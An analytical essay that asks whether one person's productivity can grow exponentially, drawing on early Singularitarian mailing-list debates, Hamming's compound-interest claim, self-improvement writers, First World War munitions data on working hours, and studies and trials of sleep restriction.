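# Can one person's productivity grow exponentially? The early Singularitarian debate

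## What the question asks and who raised it

The early Singularitarians were technology enthusiasts who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, expected people to create an intelligence greater than their own and wanted to help bring that about. Their discussions, many of them on mailing lists, often started from the observation that technology compounds. Each gain makes the next one larger, so computers double in speed at regular intervals. This raises the question of whether the productivity of a person who keeps improving can also double at regular intervals, or whether the fixed number of hours in a day limits it to slower growth.

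A culture may well differ from its individual members in this respect. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, a later blog post, points out that individuals spend much of their lives relearning what people in their culture already know, and then add a tiny fraction to it. Up close, human intelligence does not appear to improve itself, although over the long run it plainly does.

### Hours and output per hour

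Output is the amount of finished work a person produces in a given period, and productivity is output per hour worked. An identity connects them:

output = hours worked × productivity

The time ceiling is the limit on how many hours anyone can work. A week has 168 hours, so someone who now works 40 could multiply their hours by at most 4.2, and only by giving up sleep and everything else. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours, which allows a factor of at most 2.8, or about one and a half doublings.

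The identity sets no such limit on productivity. A programmer who works a steady 40 hours a week and doubles her output per hour every five years also doubles her total output every five years, for as long as she can sustain it. So the familiar remark that everybody has the same 24 hours rules out only exponential growth through longer hours. It remains unclear whether anyone can keep doubling their output per hour, and limited time may constrain that too, since practice, study and toolmaking all take hours out of the same week.

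### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. In *simplistic models of capability growth*, a post to one of the mailing lists, Johnicholas Hines (2009) offered the simplest mechanism for it. Each unit of effort raises capability by a constant amount, so steady effort produces linear growth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, which keeps the doubling time constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Capped growth slows as it approaches a fixed maximum. Typing speed roughly follows this pattern, improving quickly in the first months and then hardly at all.

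Here is one example of each, starting at 1 and gaining a tenth in the first period.

| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.20 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 3.67 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 11.00 | 1.65 |

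Each period, the linear example adds 0.1, the exponential one adds 10 per cent, and the capped one closes a tenth of the remaining distance to a maximum of 2. The faster-than-exponential example follows the formula 11 ÷ (11 − *n*), where *n* is the number of periods elapsed.

After two periods the four are almost the same, and after four they would be hard to tell apart in a noisy record. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) similarly observed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a brief stretch. This is a bigger problem in studying people than in studying industries, because a person has so few periods to observe. If each period is a year, growth of 10 per cent a year doubles productivity about every seven years, and a forty-year career ends at about 45 times the starting level. The straight line ends at 5 times that level,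 and the capped curve just short of 2. Anyone who thinks a person can grow exponentially at even this modest rate therefore has to defend a 45-fold increase over a career.

In the faster-than-exponential example, the first doubling takes 5.5 periods, the second 2.75 and the third less than 1.4, and at period 11 the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Toby Ord notes that futurists borrowed the word. But growth can outrun every exponential and still be finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's study of the mathematics, treats such growth as an important class that others have neglected. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, belongs to this class. Kurzweil believed that computing had grown this way, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every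 two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He also acknowledged that this growth stays finite.

### What counts as one person's output

The answer depends heavily on which work belongs to the person, and there are at least three ways to decide.

The strictest way to count a person's productivity includes only work done by hand or by unaided thinking. Hours and productivity then both depend on one body and one brain. Practice cannot change some of what they depend on, such as the need for sleep. This is the fixed part of the system, which its own improvements cannot change. A person who counts this way will find it easy to believe that growth is capped.

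A looser way to measure a person's productivity counts work done with tools. In *What is the Singularity?* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the improvement of people through computers and networks "intelligence amplification". He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out what the pair could do that neither could do alone. By this measure a person's output can rise quickly, though it may be hard to say who caused the improvement. An engineer whose simulations run twice as fast this year because somebody else built a better chip gets more done without becoming better at engineering. If chip speeds double on a schedule, part of her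 output might double with them, but other people would be causing the exponential growth.

The loosest way also counts work done by helpers or copies. This removes the limit on hours, because each helper adds more. Ten copies of one person have 1,680 hours a week between them. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. A similar idea came up in a lighter exchange in April 1999 on the Extropians list, the main forum for such talk in the 1990s. A poster suggested that procrastination might slow the Singularity, since people who expected to live forever would put everything off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence who became the leading Singularitarian, answered in *Re: META: Singularity, a restriction on...* (1999) that mental energy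 is information, so it should be possible to copy and paste it. His reply applies only to a mind that can be edited like a file, and no human mind could be.

Even so, more hours may not be enough. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind that merely runs faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for what it experienced as a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Speeding up a mind, like copying it, increases the hours in the identity, but no number of hours makes up for a dog's near-zero productivity at some kinds of work.

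### Vinge, the Extropians and the Singularitarians

Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" supplied the central idea. He defined the Singularity by its cause, the technological creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biological methods could improve the human mind. Such minds would make progress much faster, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The interface and biological routes would both enhance individual people, so the idea that a person might take part in this accelerating progress was there early on.

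Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but his definition of the Singularity does not depend on any particular curve. Under that definition, a Singularity could follow from slow growth that happened to cross the human level. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter he had published in a programmers' magazine the year before. The letter objected to a columnist's use of "Singularity" to mean the rapid pace of change and steep graphs of processing power.

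The personal side of the question came more from the Extropians. Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described them as futurists centred in California who combined radical technological optimism with libertarian politics. Max More, a philosopher, and T.O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, in 50 copies, and the e-mail list followed in 1991. The version of the movement's credo in The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy* calls for progress "as individuals, as organizations, and as a species" and for growth "without bound". This is an aspiration with no stated rate. The Extropians called the mechanism self-augmentation, meaning that a person, team or machine uses its abilities to increase those abilities. In 1996 Robin Hanson argued in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* that progress depends much more on small improvements across the whole economy than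 on tight self-augmenting groups.

Yudkowsky was interested in both people and machines from the start. On 18 November 1996 he announced two web pages to the list, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). "Algernon's Law" was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with current technology. "Staring into the Singularity" opened with a question that Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduced on her blog, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens once AIs do the research? The same day, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Eugene Leitl (1996) told the list that the doubling was "not true" and that computing had already entered its saturation zone.

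By the end of the decade Yudkowsky was focusing on AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) judged AI easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence and proposed a "seed AI", a program that would begin below human level, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then use the added intelligence for the next redesign. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. He also adopted the word "Singularitarian", which Mark Plus had coined, and used it for activists. *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end".

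His followers got their own mailing list in April 1999. In its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) ruled out discussion of "personal improvement techniques" and referred people who wanted it to the Extropians list, though he called such questions "entirely legitimate". The group most committed to runaway growth thus left the discussion of individual growth to another list.

SL4, the second of the two main forums, began a little later. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about the future. One participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes the list as a split from the Extropians. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first e-mail to 6 February 2000, which is consistent with a surviving post of 2 April by Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*. Yudkowsky (2002),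 in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list, where advanced subjects were preferred to a rehash of the basics.

### Kurzweil's two views of progress

Kurzweil's essay came out in 2001 and gave the expectation of exponential progress its best-known statement. Most forecasters, he wrote, hold an "intuitive linear" view: they take the pace of change they have lately lived through and extend it. He set against this a "historical exponential" view, on which the pace itself keeps rising. His example was a Nobel laureate who had told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted the hundred years as a measure of the work at the current pace. But the pace was doubling every decade, he said, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. (A pace that doubled every ten years exactly would need about 30. The shorter figure may reflect his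 further claim that the doubling time is itself shrinking.)

All of this concerns technology. When Kurzweil writes that "we humans live in a linear world", he is explaining why nobody notices the early doublings of a new technology, not describing how people's output grows. He says little about the limits of the individual. He asks whether there is a point at which humans can no longer think fast enough to keep up, and answers that for unenhanced humans there clearly is. In his account, the acceleration continues because future scientists rebuild their own minds, so their intelligence no longer has a fixed capacity. He therefore concedes the time-ceiling side's point about ordinary people, and the argument then depends on what enhancement can do.

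### The surviving record

The debate over individual growth has no known founding text and survives in scattered posts, the earliest of which are missing. Harvey Newstrom, a member of the Extropians list, recalled in June 1999 that the list had once admitted only paying members, who could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted him and reacted with horror at the loss of what he took to be five years of posting. Even so, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* worked with about 256,000 messages. Some threads are substantial, including the September 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity, from which a published selection includes fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Individual growth could also come up in asides, like the one about procrastination, and these seldom contain a worked-out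 argument. Any fuller case for compounding or for a ceiling is therefore partly a reconstruction, and only the posts themselves can show who held which view.

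## The case that one person's gains compound

The fullest statements of the case for compounding come from outside the mailing lists. The best known is by Richard Hamming (1986), in *You And Your Research*, a talk that the mathematician gave to about 200 telephone-company researchers after thirty years at Bell Labs. A computer scientist and several writers on careers and start-ups have since added versions of their own. None of them spells out the whole argument, but a reconstruction from their remarks has four steps:

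1. Knowledge makes learning faster, because new ideas are easier to grasp when they connect to old ones.
2. People who learn faster acquire more skill, and skill lets them do work that was beyond them before.
3. Good work brings opportunities, such as better problems, better colleagues and more freedom.
4. Those opportunities teach more than the earlier ones did, and the cycle starts again from a higher level.

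Each gain therefore enlarges the next, and nobody needs a longer day.

The first step is the easiest to believe. In *Superlinear Returns* (2023), the start-up investor Paul Graham compares learning to read to acquiring a machine tool, because anyone who can read learns everything else much faster. The step from work to opportunity is less certain. In a later version of his talk, Hamming told of an instructor who asked for less teaching so that he could do research. His department head promised to reduce his teaching once he had done the research. Hamming had to develop his error-correcting codes at home in his own time, and only later did his managers leave him alone to work. He also saw success get in the way of further work. Scientists who did good work were put on so many committees that they could do no more of it, and after his Nobel Prize the physicist Walter Brattain could work only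 on great problems.

The argument also assumes that gains last. Dabbura's *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, a summary of Hamming's later book of the same name, gives technical specifics a half-life of fifteen years. At that rate, an engineer at the end of a forty-year career can still use only about 16 per cent of the specifics she learned at the start. She has to replace about 4.5 per cent of her usable specifics every year to keep the total from shrinking.

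Even if every step holds, the growth need not be exponential. Suppose someone gains one unit of skill in her first year, two in her second, three in her third and so on. Her gains get larger each year, but as a share of the skill she already has, they fall from 100 per cent in the third year to 22 per cent in the tenth and 7 per cent in the thirtieth. The saying "the more you know, the more you learn" fits this pattern as well as an exponential one.

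### Hamming's compound interest

Hamming had worked with the statistician John Tukey for three or four years when he discovered that Tukey was slightly younger than he was. He stormed into the office of his department head, Hendrik Bode, and asked how anybody his age could know so much. Bode told him he would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming took this to mean that "knowledge and productivity are like compound interest." He claimed that if two people have about the same ability and one works 10 per cent more, that person will produce more than twice as much. He declined to give an interest rate but called it very high.

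His other numbers imply one. Suppose productivity grows at a rate proportional to the work a person puts in, and that over a career it multiplies by *G*. A colleague who works 10 per cent more then multiplies his by *G*^1.1, so by the end he leads by a factor of *G*^0.1. For that lead to be 2, *G* has to be 2^10, or 1,024. Even the slower worker must finish her career about 1,000 times as productive as she began it. Over 40 years this means growth of 17 per cent a year compounded continuously, or 19 per cent year on year, with a doubling every four years. (Counting the colleague's extra hours as well as his faster growth lowers the requirement to about 400-fold.)

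It is hard to think of anything in a person's work that could grow 1,000-fold over a forty-year career. A scientist who writes two papers in her first year will not write 2,000 in her fortieth. Perhaps her papers could become 1,000 times as important, but importance has no unit, and Hamming offers no measurements.

In a later version of the talk, published in 1996 as a chapter of his book, Hamming guessed that the rate must be "well over 6%", and claimed that one extra hour a day would much more than double a lifetime's output. On an eight-hour day, an extra hour is 12.5 per cent more work. By the same reasoning as before, a doubling requires the slower worker's productivity to grow 2^8, or 256-fold, over 40 years, which is about 15 per cent a year. At 6 per cent a year, the worker who put in the extra hour would be only about a third ahead after 40 years. Hamming was right that his claim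 needs a rate well above 6 per cent, but he gave no independent reason to think that people achieve one.

The Tukey story is also weak evidence for compounding. The rule concerns two people of equal ability, and Hamming said in the same passage that Tukey was a genius and he was not. Tukey had a long head start as well. He later recalled reading a chemistry journal in his home town's public library, and by his second year at university he was taking graduate courses in mathematics. Someone who starts with more ability and knowledge can stay ahead for decades while improving at an ordinary rate.

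Hamming also wondered why many of his good friends at Bell Labs, who worked as hard as he did or harder, had so little to show for it. He concluded that they misapplied their effort. For some years he set aside Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his time, to think about where computing was heading. This seems sensible, but it means that hours alone do not determine the rate of compounding. When a questioner asked about fame, Hamming recommended moving to a new area roughly every seven years, because people use up their ideas in the old one and have to start again "as a baby". Anyone who follows that advice gives up at least part of what they have accumulated every seven years, which makes forty years of unbroken compounding less plausible.

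### One per cent better every day

The popular form of the claim is much bolder. James Clear, in an excerpt from his bestseller *Atomic Habits*, writes that someone who gets 1 per cent better each day for a year will be thirty-seven times better by the end. His arithmetic is right, since 1.01^365 is 37.8. The idea predates his book. Smart Bear's *Double your productivity without more work or stress* (2009) quotes Alfred Lin, then chief operating officer of the online retailer Zappos, making the same promise about his company. At this pace, the thousandfold gain that Hamming's figures require over a career would take less than two years.

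Only a skill that starts near zero has room to grow that much. A beginner who knows 50 words of Spanish could well know 1,900 a year later. A second year at the same rate would take her to about 72,000, more than most native speakers know. A Smart Bear applies the same formula to push-ups. Someone who can do one might manage 37 after a year, but after two years the formula gives 1,369. For professional skills, the results become implausible sooner. Bernoff, in *5 reasons why kaizen continuous improvement is bullshit*, imagines a copywriter who begins the year at 100 words an hour and ends it at about 3,770. That is 63 words a minute, a respectable typing speed that would leave no time to think.

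The slow parts of a day's work also limit how much a person can produce. If she spends half her working time on e-mail and meetings that she cannot speed up, doing everything else 37 times faster will not quite double her output. A Smart Bear concludes that cutting out slow activities could double a person's productivity, but only once.

Even a lower rate becomes implausible over a career. The software developer Justin Duke suggests aiming to improve a product by 0.1 per cent a day, which compounds to 44 per cent a year. That may be realistic for a year or two, but over forty years it comes to a factor of about two million.

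Clear, the best-known advocate of compounding, largely agrees with the other side about what a person can do. In another article, he sorts growth into two types and puts most skills, including writing, programming and running, in the type where gains come quickly at first and then get harder. His examples of exponential growth are investments, businesses, website traffic and social media followers.

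### Parmer's model

Gabe Parmer (2018), in *Compounded Self Improvement*, gives the most explicit model. Parmer, who teaches computer science and supervises doctoral students, borrows the formula for compound interest:

*K* = *k′* × (1 + *r*/*n*)^(*nt*)

Here *K* is what a student knows after *t* years, *k′* is what she knew at the start, *r* is her yearly rate of gain, and *n* is the number of times the gains compound each year. In his example, after six years, a student who works six hours a day knows less than half as much as one who works eight. In another, a student overtakes one who started with twice her knowledge but makes three-quarters of her effort.

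By the same test as before, if the growth rate is proportional to hours, the eight-hour student must know at least 16 times as much after six years as at the start, and the six-hour student 8 times as much. This is believable during a doctorate. Someone who arrives knowing almost nothing about operating systems may well know 16 times as much by the end. But a beginner's rapid early progress would look much the same if it were about to level off.

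Parmer points out that his curves start to rise steeply at around three years, when doctoral students often feel their progress speeding up. But where an exponential curve seems to turn steep depends on the scale of the graph, and students might feel the same acceleration after passing a threshold, such as understanding a system well enough to change it.

The table compares what these claims require, using the slower worker wherever a claim compares two people.

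| Claim | Growth required | Doubling time | The same pace for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming: 10% more work doubles output | 1,024-fold in 40 years | 4 years | 1,024-fold |
| Hamming: an extra hour a day doubles output | 256-fold in 40 years | 5 years | 256-fold |
| Parmer: eight hours a day beats six by a factor of two | 8-fold in 6 years | 2 years | about a million-fold |
| Duke: 0.1% a day | 1.44-fold in a year | 1.9 years | about two million-fold |
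| Clear: 1% a day | 38-fold in a year | 70 days | about 10^63-fold |

In Parmer's experience, though, the rate of learning rises only logarithmically with weekly hours, and past a certain point it drops sharply. He discovered that point by burning out after two years of doctoral work, and decided that two more hours in the lab on a Saturday could do harm by cutting into recovery.

This qualification undermines his own example. If, for illustration, the rate follows the logarithm of weekly hours, then working 40 hours gives a rate only 8 per cent higher than working 30, and the twofold lead after six years shrinks to a lead of about 25 per cent. The qualification weakens Hamming's rule even more. On the same assumption, going from 40 hours to 44 raises the rate by less than 3 per cent. Even if the 40-hour worker's productivity grew 1,000-fold, the 44-hour worker would end up about 20 per cent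 ahead instead of 100 per cent.

But weak returns to extra hours help the case against the time ceiling, because they mean a person loses little by not having more hours. In Parmer's formula, a limit on hours limits the growth rate *r*, but knowledge keeps compounding at that rate, so the curve never levels off. Whether people learn this way is an empirical question. Parmer says he has no idea whether his model is true and offers it as a hypothesis that predicted the outcomes of many of his students, though not all.

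### Work that can be copied

The strongest reply to the time ceiling is that, while a plumber has to be present for every repair, a writer or programmer can finish something once and let any number of people use it. This argument doesn't depend on learning. Suppose a programmer spends 100 hours on a tool that saves each user an hour a year. If the number of users grows from ten to 10,000, the time saved each year grows from ten hours to 10,000, about five years of full-time work, without any more work from her. Scott Young, a writer on learning, starts from the similar puzzle of why some people get a million times your results when nobody can work 100 times harder than you.

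The reply refutes the claim that the value a person delivers must track the hours she works, but it doesn't show that this value can keep growing exponentially. For it to double at regular intervals, either the number of users or the value to each user has to keep doubling. A tool that starts with 1,000 users runs out of people after about 23 doublings. Books reach a limit sooner, because each reader also has only 168 hours a week, and a ten-hour book must compete with every other book for that time.

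In the terms used so far, the programmer's output is one tool, no matter how many people download it. More downloads make her work more valuable to others without increasing the amount of work she can finish next year.

The copies she uses herself do increase it. Early in Hamming's career, other laboratories employed what he called an "acre" of programmers to write instructions for their computers in binary. Bell Labs was never going to give him that many, so he set out to make the machines write the programs. A program that writes programs saves its author time on every later project, including writing a better one. This is compounding in the full sense, because the output of one round becomes an input to the next. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart built a research strategy, "bootstrapping", around the same loop.

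### Output and reward

Much of the evidence people offer for compounding concerns rewards. Graham argues that the returns to performance are "superlinear", so someone who performs twice as well often gets far more than twice the reward. He attributes this to exponential growth and thresholds. He writes that if growth rate were proportional to performance, the reward for performance *p* over time *t* would be proportional to *p*^*t*. Strictly, *p* must be the factor by which something grows each period. After ten periods, for instance, growth of 20 per cent a period yields 2.4 times as much as growth of 10 per cent, and after forty periods it yields about 32 times as much.

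In most of Graham's examples, what grows is outside the person. A start-up can grow exponentially by adding customers and staff to serve them. Fame grows because existing fans bring new ones. In both cases other people do much of the extra work. Capital is the plainest case. An investor's savings can multiply fifteenfold over 40 years at 7 per cent while she does nothing, because the employees of the companies she owns are working. Learning is the exception, because it takes place inside one person. Graham says that it grows exponentially too, but he offers no measurements.

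Even audiences may grow more slowly than the word "exponential" suggests. Clear's example is a social media account that takes six months to go from 100 followers to 200. At 1,000 followers, the next 100 take a month, and at 100,000 they take about a day. The daily gains rise, but the growth rate falls from about 12 per cent a month to 10 and then to 3.

Thresholds can make a small gain in performance look large. British cyclists had won a single Olympic gold medal since 1908 when Dave Brailsford took over as performance director in 2003 and began looking for 1 per cent improvements in everything from bike seats to hand-washing. In 2008 they won eight of the fourteen road and track events. Clear presents this as evidence of how small gains compound. But a gold medal goes to whoever finishes first, by any margin, and as Graham notes, an athlete who is a few per cent faster than everyone else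 can win every race. The riders' speed rose far less than their medal count, and they had the help of coaches, a surgeon and a wind tunnel.

Graham admits that effort, performance and return are not sharply separated, and that one person's return may be another's performance. An audience can also support later work, for instance when book sales fund a writer's next two years of research. This counts as compounding in her own output only if she then writes more, or better, per hour. If she uses the money to hire researchers, total output can keep growing, but more people are producing it.

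According to Graham, herding should have been an early case of exponential growth, since more animals produce more offspring. In practice, the supply of grazing land limited the herds, and their owners could get more land only by taking it from somebody else.

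## The case that time and the body set a ceiling

The case for a ceiling on personal growth starts from the limited hours in a working week. Most personal productivity methods, such as planning the day, batching e-mail or getting up earlier, recover wasted time. Once a person has recovered most of her wasted time, these methods can add little more and her output levels off.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest posts on the Extropians list and SL4 offer advice on saving time or, like the one by Hines, model how capability grows with effort. Hines takes the amount of effort as given.

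### Wasted time runs out

Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and wastes half of them. Each year she adopts a new method that halves the remaining waste. Her useful hours rise from 20 to 30, then to 35, 37.5 and 38.75. Although each method removes the same share of waste, her yearly gains fall from 50 per cent to 17, 7 and 3 per cent. She can never more than double her useful hours, no matter how many methods she adopts.

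More generally, if someone wastes a fraction *w* of her time, eliminating the waste can multiply her output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *w*). A tenfold gain is possible only if she wastes nine-tenths of her time. To get the thousandfold gain that Hamming's rule requires, she would have to start with about two minutes of useful work in a 40-hour week.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the premise that productivity methods only recover time can be questioned. Learning to touch-type takes time at first, then makes every later hour more productive. Recovered time can also go into learning. Someone who frees five hours a week and spends them studying, fifty weeks a year, will have studied for 10,000 hours by the end of a forty-year career. This one-time gain in weekly hours may let her keep improving.

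### How many hours there are to gain

The table gives the largest gains available to someone who now works 40 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night.

| Change | Hours a week before | Hours a week after | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work every waking hour | 40 worked | 112 worked | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Sleep 90 minutes less a night | 112 awake | 122.5 awake | 1.09 | 0.1 |
| Sleep 4 hours a day | 112 awake | 140 awake | 1.25 | 0.3 |
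| Sleep 2.5 hours a day | 112 awake | 150.5 awake | 1.34 | 0.4 |
| Sleep 2.5 hours a day and work the rest | 40 worked | 150.5 worked | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Each of these gains can be made only once. Going from 40 hours a week to 112 could sustain growth of 10 per cent a year for less than eleven years, or 2.6 per cent a year over a forty-year career.

Cutting sleep from 8 hours a night to 2.5 adds about a third to waking time. It frees 38.5 hours a week, so someone with a full-time job could nearly double their working hours without giving up any leisure, which helps explain why people have tried it.

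### The "Time=Life" thread

The Extropians considered themselves transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In December 1996, in *Time=Life* (1996), Michael Bowling asked the "hyper-productive transhumans" on the Extropians' mailing list how they fitted more activities into each unit of time. Bowling, a biology undergraduate with a part-time laboratory job, said he did nothing but study and work, apart from playing the guitar on study breaks and taking a few hours off on Saturday nights, and still had no time for countless other things he valued. Time-saving methods can't do much for someone with so little spare time.

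In one reply, David Musick recommended learning to switch between tasks almost instantly. When he worked at Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, he switched to another job whenever he had to wait more than a couple of seconds for a machine. The gain from this method comes entirely from recovering wasted time. If a worker spends a quarter of her shift waiting for machines, perfect switching raises her output by a third, but then she has no idle time left to recover.

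Natasha Vita-More offered her body-sculpting formula, in which training, nutrition, mental approach and recovery add up to muscle growth. If work follows the same formula, some of the time that looks wasted is needed for recovery, and a person who cuts it will gain fewer useful hours than she expects.

Hal Finney, a programmer and regular poster, had actually followed a system for a few years. He had bought a time-management course on audio tape while he was a project manager in a very stressful job. It taught him to write down each day's goals in a notebook and to rank them separately by importance and by urgency. Otherwise, urgent trifles such as photocopying reports for the boss would crowd out important things with no deadline, such as educating himself. He reported that the system worked well and that he got a lot done. But after a few years he tended to slip back into his "old relatively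 disorganized ways". (By then he couldn't go back to the tapes, which had melted in the trunk of his car.)

Finney doesn't say whether he still had the stressful job when his habits lapsed, so he may have stopped needing them. Still, his experience suggests a problem with the halving example, which assumes that recovered time stays recovered. If old habits return, a person has to spend some of her effort each year keeping earlier gains, and she levels off below the theoretical maximum.

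### When longer hours stop paying

The figure of 2.8 also depends on the hundredth hour of the week being as productive as the tenth. Some of the best evidence against this comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where working weeks of 70 to 90 hours were common for men. In 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up a committee on its workers' health, and the committee's investigators recorded hours and output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed these records.

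His main data consist of 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups of workers in a large factory in the Midlands. About 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths did jobs such as shaping fuze bodies and milling screw threads. Their average working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Most earned piece rates, so the factory had good records of what they produced.

Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced little or no more in 70 hours than in 56. For the same total hours, working on Sunday instead of taking a day off reduced weekly output by about 10 per cent. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

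These estimates give a much lower ceiling than 2.8. In the fitted curve, the output from an extra hour falls steadily from the full rate at 49 hours a week to zero at 63. Those last 14 hours therefore produce about as much as seven full ones, so the most productive week matches 56 hours at the full rate. That is 1.4 times the output of a 40-hour week, or about half a doubling.

Pencavel concedes that so few observations may look almost anecdotal to economists used to thousands. He concludes, more cautiously, that output above 60 hours does not respond much to changes in hours. The records may even understate fatigue, because they left out workers whom long hours had made ill, and because people making shells in wartime may have pushed themselves unusually hard. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to other work, so the 63-hour figure should not be assumed to hold for everyone. A mathematician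 might tire well before 49 hours, or might still solve a problem in hour 80.

Long weeks may also reduce output in later weeks. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, used munitions records to relate each week's output to the hours worked in that week and in adjacent weeks. He argues that a long week tires people more and leaves them less time to recover before the next one, so they work less well afterward. Someone who works 70 hours before a deadline and measures only that week's output will overestimate the gain.

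### Attempts to sleep less

Ten years after "Time=Life", Finney was still interested in finding more hours. In *Healthy, wealthy and wise*, Finney (2006) told the Extropians' successor list about an article on "how to have a 36 hour day". He was most interested in its suggestion about sleep, which led to the blog of the personal development writer Steve Pavlina. Pavlina's moderate method was to go to bed only when sleepy and get up at the same time every day, in his case 5 a.m., which saved him about 90 minutes a night. Finney, who usually got up at about nine, called the prospect of an extra hour or more a day "definitely exciting".

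Pavlina had since switched to polyphasic sleep, which replaces a night's sleep with several short naps. He napped for 20 to 30 minutes every four hours, for a total of two to three hours a day. Finney wrote that few people had succeeded with this system but that it worked great for Pavlina, which he based on Pavlina's own account.

In July 2013 members of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, organised a group trial of sleeping less. They hoped to gain four waking hours a day, or two months a year. They planned to skip a night's sleep, take a 20-minute nap every two hours, and then cut back to six naps a day, a schedule known as "Uberman". Most would then settle on "Everyman 3", a three-hour sleep and three 20-minute naps a day.

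The organiser's follow-up, *Polyphasic Sleep Seed Study*, reports that five of the fourteen people who began, including the organiser, dropped out during the planned month. Three tried to stay on Uberman indefinitely, but none lasted more than 21 days before moving to Everyman 3. After the Burning Man festival disrupted everyone's sleep, the organiser counted eight of the original fourteen as polyphasic. Two of those had flexible schedules that saved only two hours a day, and another was readapting after travelling.

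This retention rate is better than a sceptic might have expected, but it doesn't show that anyone got more done. Participants had taken cognitive tests beforehand, and members of Leverage Research, a group involved in the trial, were to process the data. A later comment, apparently by the organiser, says she never saw any more of the results. One participant who kept going used to get two hours a night of REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreaming occurs, but found that Everyman 3 provided far less. The participant planned to try a schedule with 5.5 hours of sleep instead. Compared with sleeping eight hours, that would add 16 per cent to waking time, rather than the original 25 per cent.

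One commenter thought the armed forces' apparent lack of interest in polyphasic sleep counted against it, since they pay for sleep research and would benefit from soldiers who needed little sleep. Others replied that soldiers in an emergency cannot stop for scheduled naps, so the method might suit a programmer even if it was useless to an army.

### What lost sleep costs

Someone who extends her waking day from 16 hours to 21.5, and works throughout, gains nothing if her output per hour falls by about a quarter. If she started from a 40-hour week and worked all 38.5 extra waking hours too, her output per hour could fall by almost half before her total output dropped. But she would then be working 78.5 hours a week, far past the point where the munitions workers' output peaked.

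Laboratory studies of sleep loss often measure vigilance, because it declines quickly. In a standard test, people respond as fast as they can to a signal that appears at irregular intervals. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky, Wesensten, Thorne and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. In the three-hour group, responses slowed and lapses increased steadily over the seven days.

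Milder sleep restriction adds up too. In a two-week experiment on 48 healthy adults, some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night, while others went three nights without sleep. The four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse on every cognitive task. By the end, even six hours a night had produced deficits comparable to those from up to two nights without sleep. Yet the participants' ratings of their own sleepiness hardly rose after the first few days, and they were largely unaware of how much they had declined. This is a serious problem for testimonials like Pavlina's, because feeling fine on very little sleep is poor evidence that a person is unimpaired, though some people may be.

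The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how long a person can stay awake each day without building up a deficit. Lapses increased almost linearly with the total time spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day, which leaves a little over eight hours for sleep. If that holds for most people, the conventional 16-hour waking day is already about as long as they can sustain.

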